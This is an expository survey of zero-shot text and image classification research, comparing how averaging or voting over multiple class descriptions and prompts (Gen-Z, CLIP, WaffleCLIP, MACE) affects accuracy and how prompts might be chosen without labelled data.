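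### Gen-Z and the direction of scoring

Gen-Z, which works in the generative direction, adds up the probabilities of the text given each description of a class:

ŷ = argmax over c of Σ p(x | z), summed over z in Z_c,

where Z_c is the set of descriptions of class c. Kumar and colleagues derive this sum by assuming that all classes are equally common and that all descriptions of a class are equally likely. If the classes have different numbers of descriptions, the second assumption calls for an average instead of a sum. Otherwise a class would gain an advantage just by having more descriptions.

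They ran each test ten times with randomly chosen paraphrases, up to ten per class. For comparison, they combined several descriptions in the discriminative direction by adding up p(z | x), the probability of each description given the text. A corrected version of this method first divides that probability by the description's probability without the text. The table gives macro-F1 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, first with one description per class and then with several.

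| Dataset | Text given description | Description given text | Description given text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 87.1 → 91.7 | 65.9 → 43.6 | 75.7 → 72.3 |
| Yelp reviews, two classes | 85.4 → 89.9 | 64.2 → 76.7 | 70.2 → 75.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 64.9 → 77.0 | 34.8 → 37.9 | 54.6 → 72.0 |
| Hate speech about national origin | 50.4 → 56.3 | 50.8 → 63.2 | 54.9 → 55.7 |
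| Tweets (Tweet3) | 42.2 → 41.1 | 35.5 → 31.9 | 39.7 → 43.0 |
| Average change over 17 datasets | +5.2 | −3.6 | +2.5 |

On SST2, using several descriptions raised the generative method's macro-F1 by 4.6 points but lowered that of plain label scoring by 22.3 points, to 43.6. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 33 on two equally common classes, so 43.6 suggests that the label-scoring ensemble put most of the reviews in one class.

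Plain label scoring got worse on 12 of the 17 datasets but improved on the other 5, including gains of 12.5 points on the Yelp reviews and 12.4 on hate speech about national origin, where it ended up well ahead of Gen-Z. Gen-Z improved on 16 datasets and lost 1.1 points on Tweet3. The corrected method improved on 13 and got worse on 4. Since the correction turns an average loss into an average gain, much of the harm probably comes from descriptions that get a high or low probability whatever the text.

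The generative gains levelled off between six and ten descriptions, so a user has little reason to generate dozens. Results also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation on SST2 falling from 0.6 to 0.2 points.

Kumar and colleagues also compared three ways of averaging the probabilities. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest probability, the harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest, and the geometric mean comes from averaging the logarithms. The choice matters because the probability of a whole text is tiny and can vary by a factor of thousands between descriptions.

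Suppose each class has two descriptions, with log-probabilities of −100 and −110 for Company and −103 and −104 for Fruit. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is higher for Company, because one Company description fits the text better than either Fruit description. The geometric mean is higher for Fruit, whose average log-probability is −103.5, compared with −105 for Company. The harmonic mean is also higher for Fruit, because the other Company description fits much worse than either Fruit description.

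The choice of mean made little difference to Gen-Z, with the arithmetic mean slightly ahead overall and the harmonic mean ahead in smaller models. For label scoring, the arithmetic mean was almost always best, and the harmonic mean got sharply worse as the number of descriptions grew. This would be expected if a single improbable description can greatly lower the score of its class. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so the results may not carry over to current chat models.

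### Votes over reworded prompts in newer language models

Recent tests with chat models mostly use voting and reword the whole prompt, not just the class descriptions. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational, for sorting TREC questions by the type of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, depending on which prompt it was given. Liu reports that a majority vote over ten prompts raised mean accuracy by about 9% and reduced the standard deviation of the agreement between prompts by about 90%.

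With ten prompts per vote, agreement reached 0.95. Some of that agreement may come from overlap, because two random sets of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Liu also notes that voting doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct. If most prompts lead to the same mistake, voting produces that mistake more consistently. Both models tested, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, are small and dated.

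*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) also tests voting, using nine open models and the newer GPT-5.2. In the UKP collection, the model decides whether a sentence argues for or against a position, such as one on nuclear energy, or contains no argument. In Args.me, the only options are for and against. The researchers wrote four prompts by hand, two brief and two more detailed. Two of the four asked for a word and the other two for a single letter.

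Votes from four prompts can tie, so the researchers also asked the model to rate its certainty in each answer from 0 to 100%. They compared three voting rules. A simple vote breaks ties at random, a tiebreak vote uses the certainties only when there is a tie, and a weighted vote adds up the certainties for each class. If three prompts lead to "for" with a certainty of 30% each and one leads to "against" with 95%, "for" wins the simple and tiebreak votes, but "against" wins the weighted vote by 95 to 90.

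| Voting rule | Average gain on UKP | Average gain on Args.me |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Tiebreak | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Weighted | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |

The weighted vote did worse on UKP partly because the stated certainties were unreliable. Llama 3.1 with 3 billion parameters often gave a certainty of 0% even though its answers were better than chance. Using certainty only to break ties limits the effect of such errors.

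With the tiebreak rule, the strongest models gained less than the average on Args.me, where they had little room to improve.

| Model | UKP, average of four prompts | UKP, vote | Args.me, average of four prompts | Args.me, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 71.4% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 80.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

The baseline is the average accuracy of the four prompts, which is what a user could expect from picking one at random. The gain over the best prompt would be smaller. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so their answers varied even for the same prompt. A vote over four runs of a single prompt might have produced some of the same improvement, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the different wordings contributed.

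Pietroń and colleagues also removed one prompt at a time on UKP. On average, three prompts scored 0.3 to 2.7 points lower than four for nine of the ten models, and the same for the other. Dropping a weak prompt sometimes helped, as with Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.9%. But the best prompt to drop differed between models, and GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b did best with all four. A user without labelled data therefore could not have safely chosen which prompt to drop.

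Every extra prompt requires another full run of the language model, whereas CLIP can reuse its stored averages. Subasic and colleagues developed a selective method that needs about twice the compute of a single prompt instead of five times as much. It kept 86% of the improvement in consistency from using all five prompts. Users might not keep the same share of any gain in accuracy, because consistency and accuracy are different measures.

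As of late 2026, there seems to be no published test that rewords only the class definitions, combines a current language model's answers and checks the result against human labels. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* came close, with three wordings for each of seven definitions, but it used them to measure disagreement rather than to take a majority vote. The gain from voting over reworded definitions with a current model is therefore a guess from similar cases, of which the gains of 2.4 and 0.5 points for GPT-5.2 are probably the closest.

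## Why does averaging over descriptions help, and when does it fail?

Every description gives scores that are partly wrong. Some of the error comes from the description's wording and would differ with another description. The rest is common to all the descriptions, for instance because the model processes the input sentence incorrectly. Averaging reduces the error that varies with the wording but not the shared error.

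### How much error averaging removes

Suppose the news agency runs its classifier with k different descriptions of each class. In run i, Company's lead over Fruit differs by an error e_i from the lead that perfect descriptions would give. Across sentences, each error has an average of zero and a variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

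Var(ē) = (1/k²) [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

As k grows, (1 − ρ)/k shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a multiple of σ.

| Descriptions | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

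Suppose perfect descriptions would give Company a lead of 0.02 on certain sentences, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single description then gets 16% of these sentences wrong. With ρ = 0.5, the average of ten descriptions gets 9% wrong, and the average of an unlimited number would still get 8% wrong. If the errors were independent, the average of ten would get less than 0.1% wrong.

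The calculation assumes that the errors average out to zero. If every description favours Company by 0.03, so does their average. Averaging also can't remove a language model's constant preference for one label word if all the variants use the same label words. Picco and colleagues expect their ensemble to reduce both the variance and the bias of single runs, but it can reduce bias only if the descriptions are biased in different directions.

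Less accurate descriptions can work as well in an average if their errors are less correlated. If ten descriptions have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ = 0.5, their average error has variance 0.55σ². Ten more varied descriptions with twice the error variance but ρ = 0.2 have nearly the same result, 2σ² × 0.28 = 0.56σ². This may be how UDEBO beat the original descriptions on two datasets where every generator alone did worse than the originals.

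### When a majority is right

Votes follow a similar logic. With two classes and three independent votes, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With three votes, the majority is right 78.4% of the time for p = 0.7 and 35.2% for p = 0.4. With nine votes, the figures are 90.1% and 26.7%. Extra votes therefore help on sentences that most descriptions get right and hurt on the others.

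Average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether voting will help. Suppose there are two classes, every description is right on the same half of the agency's sentences, and each independently has a 40% chance of being right on any sentence in the other half. A single description is 70% accurate, but a vote of three is only 67.6% accurate. Voting can do better with more than two classes, because the wrong votes may be split among several classes. If 40% of descriptions lead to the right class and 20% to each of three wrong ones, a large enough vote will usually pick the right class.

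### Averaged probabilities in recent models

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured both the benefit of averaging and the error that prompts share in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They asked seven models that read images and text to label inputs as safe or unsafe, using 15 prompts that differed in wording and in whether the model could add to its answer. For a given input, the probability of "unsafe" varied across prompts with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. With a typical prompt, the models' stated confidence was also 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

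The researchers scored the probabilities by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. This loss is very large for confident mistakes. Suppose an input is unsafe, and two prompts give it unsafe probabilities of 90% and 1%. Their losses are 0.11 and 4.61, or 2.36 on average, but the averaged probability of 45.5% has a loss of only 0.79. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the prompts' average loss. The averaged probability can still produce the wrong label, and a classifier with a 50% threshold would label this input safe.

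The average is not guaranteed to beat the best prompt, but it did so for 13 of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to find the best prompt. Averaging three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement from averaging all 15, while five achieved 76% and seven achieved 83%. The variance formula implies similarly diminishing returns. Whatever the correlation, three prompts should remove 71% of the variance that 15 remove, and seven should remove 92%.

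To see how much error remained, the researchers compared the average with a constant prediction of 40.3%, the share of unsafe examples in the training data of the UnsafeBench benchmark. The average had a lower loss than this constant for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench. On the other benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, the constant did better for five of the seven, even though it ignores the input. The averaged scores were still useful for ranking, since an unsafe input scored higher than a safe one about 73% of the time.

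### Random words instead of descriptions

If averaging mainly removes noise, the content of the descriptions may hardly matter. That would explain why, in tests by Roth and colleagues, random text helped CLIP as much as class details written by GPT-3. The details came from a method Menon and Vondrick introduced in 2023, which puts each detail in its own sentence and averages CLIP's similarities between the image and all the sentences for a class. Roth and colleagues' random version, WaffleCLIP, used 30 texts per class, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m".

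The researchers also reassigned the GPT-3 details in several ways, which reveals more about the cause.

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy, eight datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's details for that class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Random GPT-3 details, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Random GPT-3 details, different for each class | 56.82% |
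| The same, with five times as many details | 58.02% |
| The full list of details for another class | 55.03% |

Giving every class the same random details kept about two thirds of the gain. When each class got different random details, accuracy fell below that of plain CLIP, but using five times as many details restored most of the gain. This is probably because noise common to all classes largely cancels when CLIP compares their scores, while noise that differs between classes has to be averaged out.

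The last row shows that the details affect CLIP's scores. A list written for another class shifts the scores in a consistent direction, so averaging can't remove the error. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 43.3% with the right lists to 33.6% with the wrong ones. It hardly changed on birds and pets, perhaps because many details of one bird or dog also fit another.

Roth and colleagues then replaced the average with the maximum, scoring each class only by its best-matching detail. Across 11 datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. They argue that if the details carried useful meaning, picking the best one should have helped. This is weaker evidence than the swapped lists, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one with a large positive error, so a maximum could do badly even if the details were informative. *Image Recognition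 with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) also found an advantage for averaging with the newer model SigLIP 2. Both methods of averaging templates beat every single template, and matching each image to its nearest template did worse than averaging.

Random text did slightly better than hand-written templates. WaffleCLIP's random text averaged 56.31% accuracy over the 11 datasets, compared with 55.58% for 30 of CLIP's 80 templates, such as "A tattoo of a {class}.", and was ahead on eight datasets. But a template about tattoos changes what kind of picture the sentence describes, so the templates may have added errors.

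Averaging over descriptions that contain random words may reduce the error that comes from using one particular sentence, because the words pass through the text encoder along with the class name. Adding random noise directly to CLIP's text vectors instead brought no notable gain, which makes sense because copies scattered evenly around a vector average back to that vector.

### Do generated details add anything?

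Naming the broad category, such as food or breed, improved CLIP's accuracy more than adding a list of details did. With a single prompt per class, it raised average accuracy over the eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.96%, although only five of them used a category name. Combining the category with random text gave 59.47% according to the paper, but the results for the individual datasets average 59.7%. Adding GPT-3's details as well gave 60.21%, about half a point above the 59.7%. Most of this gain came from satellite images, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.6%. On three further datasets, of flowers, aircraft and cars, the details barely changed the average.

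GPT-3's details also changed more of CLIP's predictions than random text did, even on datasets where the details gave lower accuracy. With two other versions of CLIP, the details beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points. So the two give similar accuracy but don't have the same effect on individual predictions.

Later studies removed the class name from the sentences with details, so those sentences could no longer act as variations on the name. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) gave CLIP one prompt with the name, such as "An image of apple pie.", and separate prompts with details, such as "crispy brown crust". Even with the best weighting of name and details, the GPT-3 details added at most 0.4 points on five of seven datasets. The researchers then used sample images of each class to select five details that separated it from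 similar classes. This raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.8% on birds, from 43.1% to 47.2% on textures and from 63.0% to 66.4% on flowers. The meaning of the details can therefore help, but the researchers needed labelled images to find the helpful ones.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, removed the class name from the prompt and kept only the details. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%, which they take as evidence that the details carry little visual information. However, 15.5% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The test also measures how well the details replace the name, while a user needs to know how much they add to it. With the name back in the prompt, choosing five details per class with the help of labelled images gave 59.5%, the same as the unselected GPT-3 details. Using 100 details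 per class gave 60.8%.

Full sentences seem to work better than short lists of details. *Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models* (Khattak, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) compared several ensembles on ImageNet with the same version of CLIP.

| Descriptions | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One template | 66.7% |
| GPT-3 details | 68.0% |
| 80 hand-written templates | 68.3% |
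| Random words and characters | 68.3% |
| Full sentences by GPT-3 (CuPL) | 69.6% |

GPT-3 writes CuPL's sentences by answering several questions about each class, such as what it looks like. CuPL's lead of 1.3 points over random text may partly reflect the number of descriptions, which differed between methods. Results on texture photographs are stronger evidence that averaging alone doesn't explain CuPL's gains. CuPL's sentences raised accuracy on these photographs from 44.6% to 54.0%, while random text made no difference to textures in Roth and colleagues' tests with a smaller version of CLIP.

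Some of the benefit may come from familiar phrasing rather than information about the class. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) trained a language model to write descriptions that closely matched the images of each class, according to CLIP or one of six similar models. In 33 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, these descriptions gave more accurate classifications than CLIP's 80 templates. But in 10 of those 33, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions contained any information about the class. One of the uninformative ones was "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. Such captions are common on the web, where these models' training data comes from. The method needs labelled images for training, so it isn't available to a zero-shot user.

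### False, vague and unusable details

Generated descriptions can be wrong or too vague. Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, found "short stubby beak" in a description of the cactus wren, whose beak is fairly long and curved. They also found details such as "various colors", which fit many of the birds and so can't separate them. Vague details can also lower accuracy. On photographs of cars, GPT-3's details lowered CLIP's accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%, while random text raised it slightly, to 58.9%. Roth and colleagues suspect that similar details for several BMW models moved their vectors too close together.

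A detail can also be true of a class in general but false of the images in a particular dataset. Gare and colleagues note that "red" usually fits strawberries but is wrong for every strawberry in a dataset of black-and-white sketches. Roth and colleagues' results on unusual images suggest that such mismatches matter.

| Images | Name only | GPT-3's details | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 40.7% | 41.1% | 42.0% |
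| Artworks and other renditions | 66.0% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| Difficult photographs | 29.6% | 29.2% | 31.5% |

The details were worse than random text on all three sets, and worse than the bare template on two. Accuracy on the sketches still rose a little, so one bad detail needn't spoil the whole ensemble. Gare and colleagues found the same pattern with another version of CLIP, where accuracy rose 2.2 points on sketches and fell 0.8 points on renditions.

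Accurate descriptions don't help if the classifier hasn't learned to connect them to what is in the pictures. Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024), in *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*, had people check GPT-4's descriptions for a few classes each of birds, aircraft and cars, and these people judged 96%, 90% and 96% of the statements correct. Yet adding the descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy on birds only from 50.5% to 50.7%, and slightly lowered it on cars. After Saha and colleagues trained CLIP further on images paired with such descriptions, its accuracy on classes left out of this training rose by 4 to 5 points on average.

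### Averaging different questions

The variance formula assumes that all the descriptions refer to the same thing. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026) shows that results can vary more when they don't. Its system finds the people in a photograph and uses CLIP to pick the one that best fits a phrase. Of the six phrases tested, "a person" and "a human" led to different choices in 17% of 263 photographs, and "a woman" and "a boy with a hat" did so in 46%.

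A system should usually choose differently when asked for a woman and for a boy, though Deka and colleagues describe this as instability under overlapping descriptions. Averaging scores across phrases that describe different people favours whoever fits all the phrases moderately well. Suppose a woman scores 0.30 for "a woman" and 0.20 for "a boy with a hat", while a distant figure scores 0.26 for both. The distant figure has the higher average, 0.26 against 0.25, although the woman is a better match for "a woman".

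The researchers conclude that averaging fails to improve the choices and often makes them worse. Their evidence is example photographs, and they didn't score the choices against correct answers, so we don't know how often this happens. Their argument is still sound, and it also applies to text. If one generated description of Company covers only listed firms and another includes charities, part of their disagreement comes from defining the class differently.

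Competing definitions, such as those that require three or 50 people for a protest, may not share a target. Suppose one codebook requires at least 50 people, another excludes strikes and a third requires a political demand. A majority vote would count any event that meets two of the three conditions. It would include a political rally of ten people and a political strike of a thousand, but not a political strike of ten. None of the codebooks contains this rule, so the resulting count doesn't measure protests under any of their definitions. A researcher who is unsure which definition to use learns more from a separate result for each one.

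Very similar paraphrases make similar errors, so averaging them removes little of the error. More varied descriptions have less correlated errors, but they are also more likely to change what the class includes, which limits how varied an ensemble should be.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Voting over several descriptions can make a classifier's answers more consistent but less accurate. Suppose there are two classes, and for some sentences each description has only a 40% chance of giving the right one. Two independent runs with one description each agree on 52% of these sentences. Two independent votes of nine descriptions each agree on 61%, but accuracy falls from 40% to 27%. A user without labeled data would see the agreement improve and have no way to notice the drop in accuracy.

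Disagreement between descriptions is more informative. On both benchmarks in Weng, Li and Martin's tests, every model made more errors on the inputs whose scores varied most between prompts than on those whose scores varied least. If the agency's descriptions give conflicting results for a sentence, the agency has a reason to check that sentence by hand.

### What the extra descriptions cost

When images and text are encoded separately and the text vectors are stored, a larger ensemble adds little work, and writing the descriptions can take more work than encoding them. Khattak and colleagues point out that descriptions written by a language model don't carry over to other classes, so every new class needs new requests to that model. Very large sets of descriptions also add little accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a method with up to 1,842 descriptions per class reached 64.2% on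 ImageNet, while WaffleCLIP reached 63.3% with 30.

Classifying 100,000 sentences one at a time with a prompted language model takes 300,000 runs if you use three prompts and 1.5 million if you use 15. If the gains followed the pattern in Weng, Li and Martin's tests, the first 300,000 runs would bring 60% of the improvement, and getting the remaining 40% would take another 1.2 million.

Labelled examples can make most of the runs used for averaging unnecessary. On UnsafeBench, the 15-prompt average had a mean loss of 0.624. Weng, Li and Martin then used about 8,100 labelled examples to choose one prompt and correct its probabilities, which reduced the loss to 0.546 with a single run per input. On HoliSafe-Bench, which they had not used for the correction, that prompt had a loss of 0.680. An average of all 15 prompts, corrected with the same UnsafeBench labels, had a loss of 0.651 there, so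 the extra runs still helped when the data changed.

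## Can good descriptions be picked without labelled data?

Several scores that need no labels pick better-than-average wordings on many datasets. But each fails on some datasets, and a user without labels usually can't tell which ones.

Picco and colleagues state the problem formally. Write φ(D, S) for the accuracy of a classifier that uses the class descriptions D on the texts S. The best descriptions are then

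D* = argmax over D of φ(D, S).

The news agency needs labels to calculate φ for every candidate and keep the best. If it has none, it has to use something it can observe instead, such as the model's confidence or how often the descriptions agree.

Any substitute for labels depends on an assumption about the model. When two wordings disagree, the model's scores and predictions are the same whichever wording is right, so any measure calculated from them will favour the same wording. Only experiments with labels can show how often confidence or agreement goes with accuracy.

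### Choosing the most confident description

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. With natural logarithms, the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90. Picco and colleagues rank the descriptions of a class by the entropy of the model's predictions and keep the one with the lowest.

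This rule can select bad descriptions because entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the 0.9. If a new Company description makes the model confidently label a sentence about orchards as Company, the entropy still improves. If a description made the model give Company 99% on every sentence, the entropy would be just 0.06, even though the model wouldn't be distinguishing between classes.

Picco and colleagues tested whether entropy was related to F1, using 100 generated descriptions per class. Lower entropy went with higher F1 on OntoNotes (p = 0.03), but they found no significant link on MedMentions (p = 0.50). On the relation datasets, they found a negative correlation for FewRel and none for WikiZS. The p-values come from a sign test, which uses only the direction of an effect, so the OntoNotes result doesn't show that the link is strong.

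The rule was a poor way to choose descriptions. The researchers tested it on four datasets, applying it to the texts from each of their four generators separately and to all the generated texts together. The lowest-entropy descriptions had a higher macro-F1 than the originals in only 3 of these 20 cases.

Poor candidates could explain that, since many of the generated texts were nonsense. But the results for the combined pool suggest that the rule also contributed.

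| Dataset | Original descriptions | Lowest entropy within one generator, average of four | Lowest entropy among all generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 29.1% | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| MedMentions | 21.7% | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| FewRel | 17.9% | 17.2% | 16.5% |
| WikiZS | 31.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |

If low entropy pointed to good descriptions, having four times as many candidates should have helped. Instead, macro-F1 was slightly lower on every dataset.

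The rule can rank odd texts above faithful ones, as the texts for works of art show. The GPT-2 continuation that advertised iTunes and ended with "Bookmark this page" had an entropy of 0.452. It ranked above a faithful paraphrase, which began "The titles of books, songs, TV programs and other creations" and had an entropy of 0.471. The text with the lowest entropy among the published examples, 0.426, describes titles as "the names of the creators of those works". Picco and colleagues don't give the F1 of these individual texts, so the odd ones may have worked better than their wording suggests. CLIP did well with some descriptions that contained no information about the class.

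### Confident answers that also vary

A better measure would penalise a description that produces the same answer for everything. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, use mutual information, which is high when the model is confident about each text but gives different answers to different texts:

I = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ H(p_i).

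Here p_i is the list of class probabilities for text i, and p̄ is the average of these lists over all n texts. The table applies the formula to four ways a model might sort 100 of the agency's sentences.

| Model's answers | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% Company for all 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 90% Company for 50, 90% Fruit for 50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
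| 100% Company for 90, 100% Fruit for 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 100% Company for 50, 100% Fruit for 50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The useless description in the first row now gets the lowest possible score. But if 90 of the 100 sentences are about companies, the description in the third row could classify every sentence correctly, while the one in the fourth row scores twice as high despite getting at least 40 wrong. Mutual information also stays the same if the model swaps the two classes throughout.

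Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, with 20 prompt templates and 500 texts for each. With the largest version of GPT-3, the chosen template was more accurate than the average one on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, its accuracy was 90% of the way from the average template's to the best one's. If the average template were 60% accurate and the best 80%, the chosen template would be 78% accurate.

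The method was unreliable with smaller models on the COPA and WiC datasets, where hardly any template did better than guessing. Even with the largest model, accuracy on these two would have dropped sharply without the top-ranked template. As a safeguard, the researchers suggest combining the five templates with the highest mutual information. On seven of the eight datasets, this was at least as accurate as combining all 20, with a quarter of the computation.

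Sorensen and colleagues also found that when only a few labelled examples were available, choosing templates by mutual information worked better than choosing them by measured accuracy. With more labels, accuracy was often the better guide. This is unsurprising, because it can take hundreds of labels to tell two similar wordings apart. They warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee high accuracy, and that users need some idea of how high it must be for their task. Finding that out would usually require labels from a similar task.

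A broader comparison gave less impressive results. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the main label-free methods on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. No method was best on every dataset. The detailed results are for OPT 2.7B, a small model, but the paper reports much the same pattern for nine other models with up to 66 billion parameters.

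The existing method with the best average result picked the prompt whose predictions were spread most evenly across the classes, without using confidence. The prompts it picked reached 87.8% of the best prompt's macro-F1 (0.597 against 0.680). It did well on balanced datasets and poorly on unbalanced ones, as expected from the fourth row of the table above. Yang and colleagues combined this method with per-text confidence and reached 95.0%, but they developed the combination on the same 13 datasets, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

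They also excluded datasets with a large class imbalance and datasets where every prompt did worse than a random baseline. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a user without labels can't check either condition.

Selecting prompts by low entropy worked better in Yang and colleagues' tests than in Picco and colleagues'. Choosing the lowest-entropy prompt separately for each text was among the best methods on balanced datasets. This may be because Yang and colleagues reviewed and corrected all their prompts by hand, so there were no advertisements or invented news reports to choose from. Confidence may be a reasonable guide only when the prompts have already been checked.

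### Choosing the most familiar wording

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is low for common phrases. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposes that prompts with lower perplexity work better because similar wording appeared more often in the model's training data. The paper reports that lower perplexity correlates well with better performance, and uses perplexity to pick prompts from a set of paraphrases.

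*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a similar result for templates on four datasets. Choosing by perplexity gave the second-best template about 60% of the time and the best about 10% of the time, and it almost never gave one that couldn't separate the classes.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, however, the prompts with the lowest perplexity did worse than the average prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because their prompts could put the input anywhere, while the earlier work on perplexity always put it first. Perplexity also doesn't depend on the classifier's predictions, so a fluent but false description of Fruit could have a lower perplexity than an accurate one with unusual botanical terms.

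### Treating descriptions as annotators

Agreement between descriptions is another possible guide. Basile and colleagues treat each description as an annotator and estimate its reliability with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model built for crowdsourced labels. Crowdsourcing poses a similar problem, because some annotators are careful, others answer at random, and nobody knows the right labels.

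MACE assumes that every text has one true class. On each text, description j leads to the true class with probability θ_j. Otherwise it produces a label at random, according to its own habits. If ξ_j(c) is the probability that such a random label is class c, then

P(description j gives c | true class g) = θ_j · 1[c = g] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(c),

where 1[c = g] equals 1 if c is the true class and 0 if not.

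The true classes and the reliabilities are both unknown, so the fitting procedure estimates them together. In outline, it starts from a rough guess at the true classes and gives a high θ to descriptions that often match it. It then guesses the classes again, giving those descriptions more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose the agency has three descriptions with θ values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and random labels are equally likely to be Company or Fruit. For one sentence, the first description leads to Company and the other two lead to Fruit. If the true class is Company, the probability of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116. If it is Fruit, the probability is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021. If the two classes are equally common, MACE therefore gives Company a probability of 85%, although a majority vote would choose Fruit.

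The calculation treats the random labels as independent. That is plausible for people who work separately, but here every "annotator" is the same model given a different description. If eight of ten descriptions cause the same mistakes, MACE will tend to rate those eight as reliable and the two better ones as unreliable.

Basile and colleagues compared the ranking by θ with the ranking by true F1 on seven datasets, using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Their baseline was Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged over pairs of descriptions.

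| Dataset | MACE's θ and true F1 | Cohen's kappa and true F1 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, two classes) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Yelp (reviews, two classes) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| StanceCat (stance on Catalan independence) | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Yelp Full (reviews, five classes) | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| SubJ (subjective or objective) | 0.09 | 0.20 |

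The ranking was excellent for two-class sentiment and almost useless for three of the other datasets. On the two sentiment datasets, simple agreement was nearly as good as MACE. The correlations are also imprecise because there were few descriptions. For example, the paper lists only three hand-written alternatives to the class names and three translations for IMDB.

MACE also assigns each text a final class, in effect by a weighted vote. The next table gives macro-F1 for the class name alone, and for MACE and a majority vote over three sets of descriptions.

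| Dataset | Class name | Templates, MACE / majority | Hand-written, MACE / majority | Translations, MACE / majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 66.2 | 68.1 / 67.2 | 66.3 / 66.2 | 68.7 / 66.5 |
| Yelp | 66.8 | 73.3 / 72.3 | 69.8 / 68.3 | 74.9 / 72.5 |
| StanceCat | 32.4 | 30.8 / 31.4 | 33.1 / 28.0 | 31.5 / 31.0 |
| AG News | 10.9 | 8.2 / 8.1 | 9.7 / 9.9 | 10.3 / 24.8 |
| Yelp Full | 31.3 | 7.4 / 34.7 | 33.5 / 31.0 | 7.4 / 34.0 |
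| CoLA | 38.7 | 41.9 / 40.6 | 38.7 / 38.7 | 47.3 / 47.1 |
| SubJ | 52.1 | 54.5 / 51.7 | 55.2 / 50.0 | 43.3 / 45.7 |

Combining descriptions did worse than using the class name in 17 of the 42 results and the same in 3, although the paper states that it did better in all cases. That claim holds only for the best of the six combinations on each dataset, and finding the best one requires labels.

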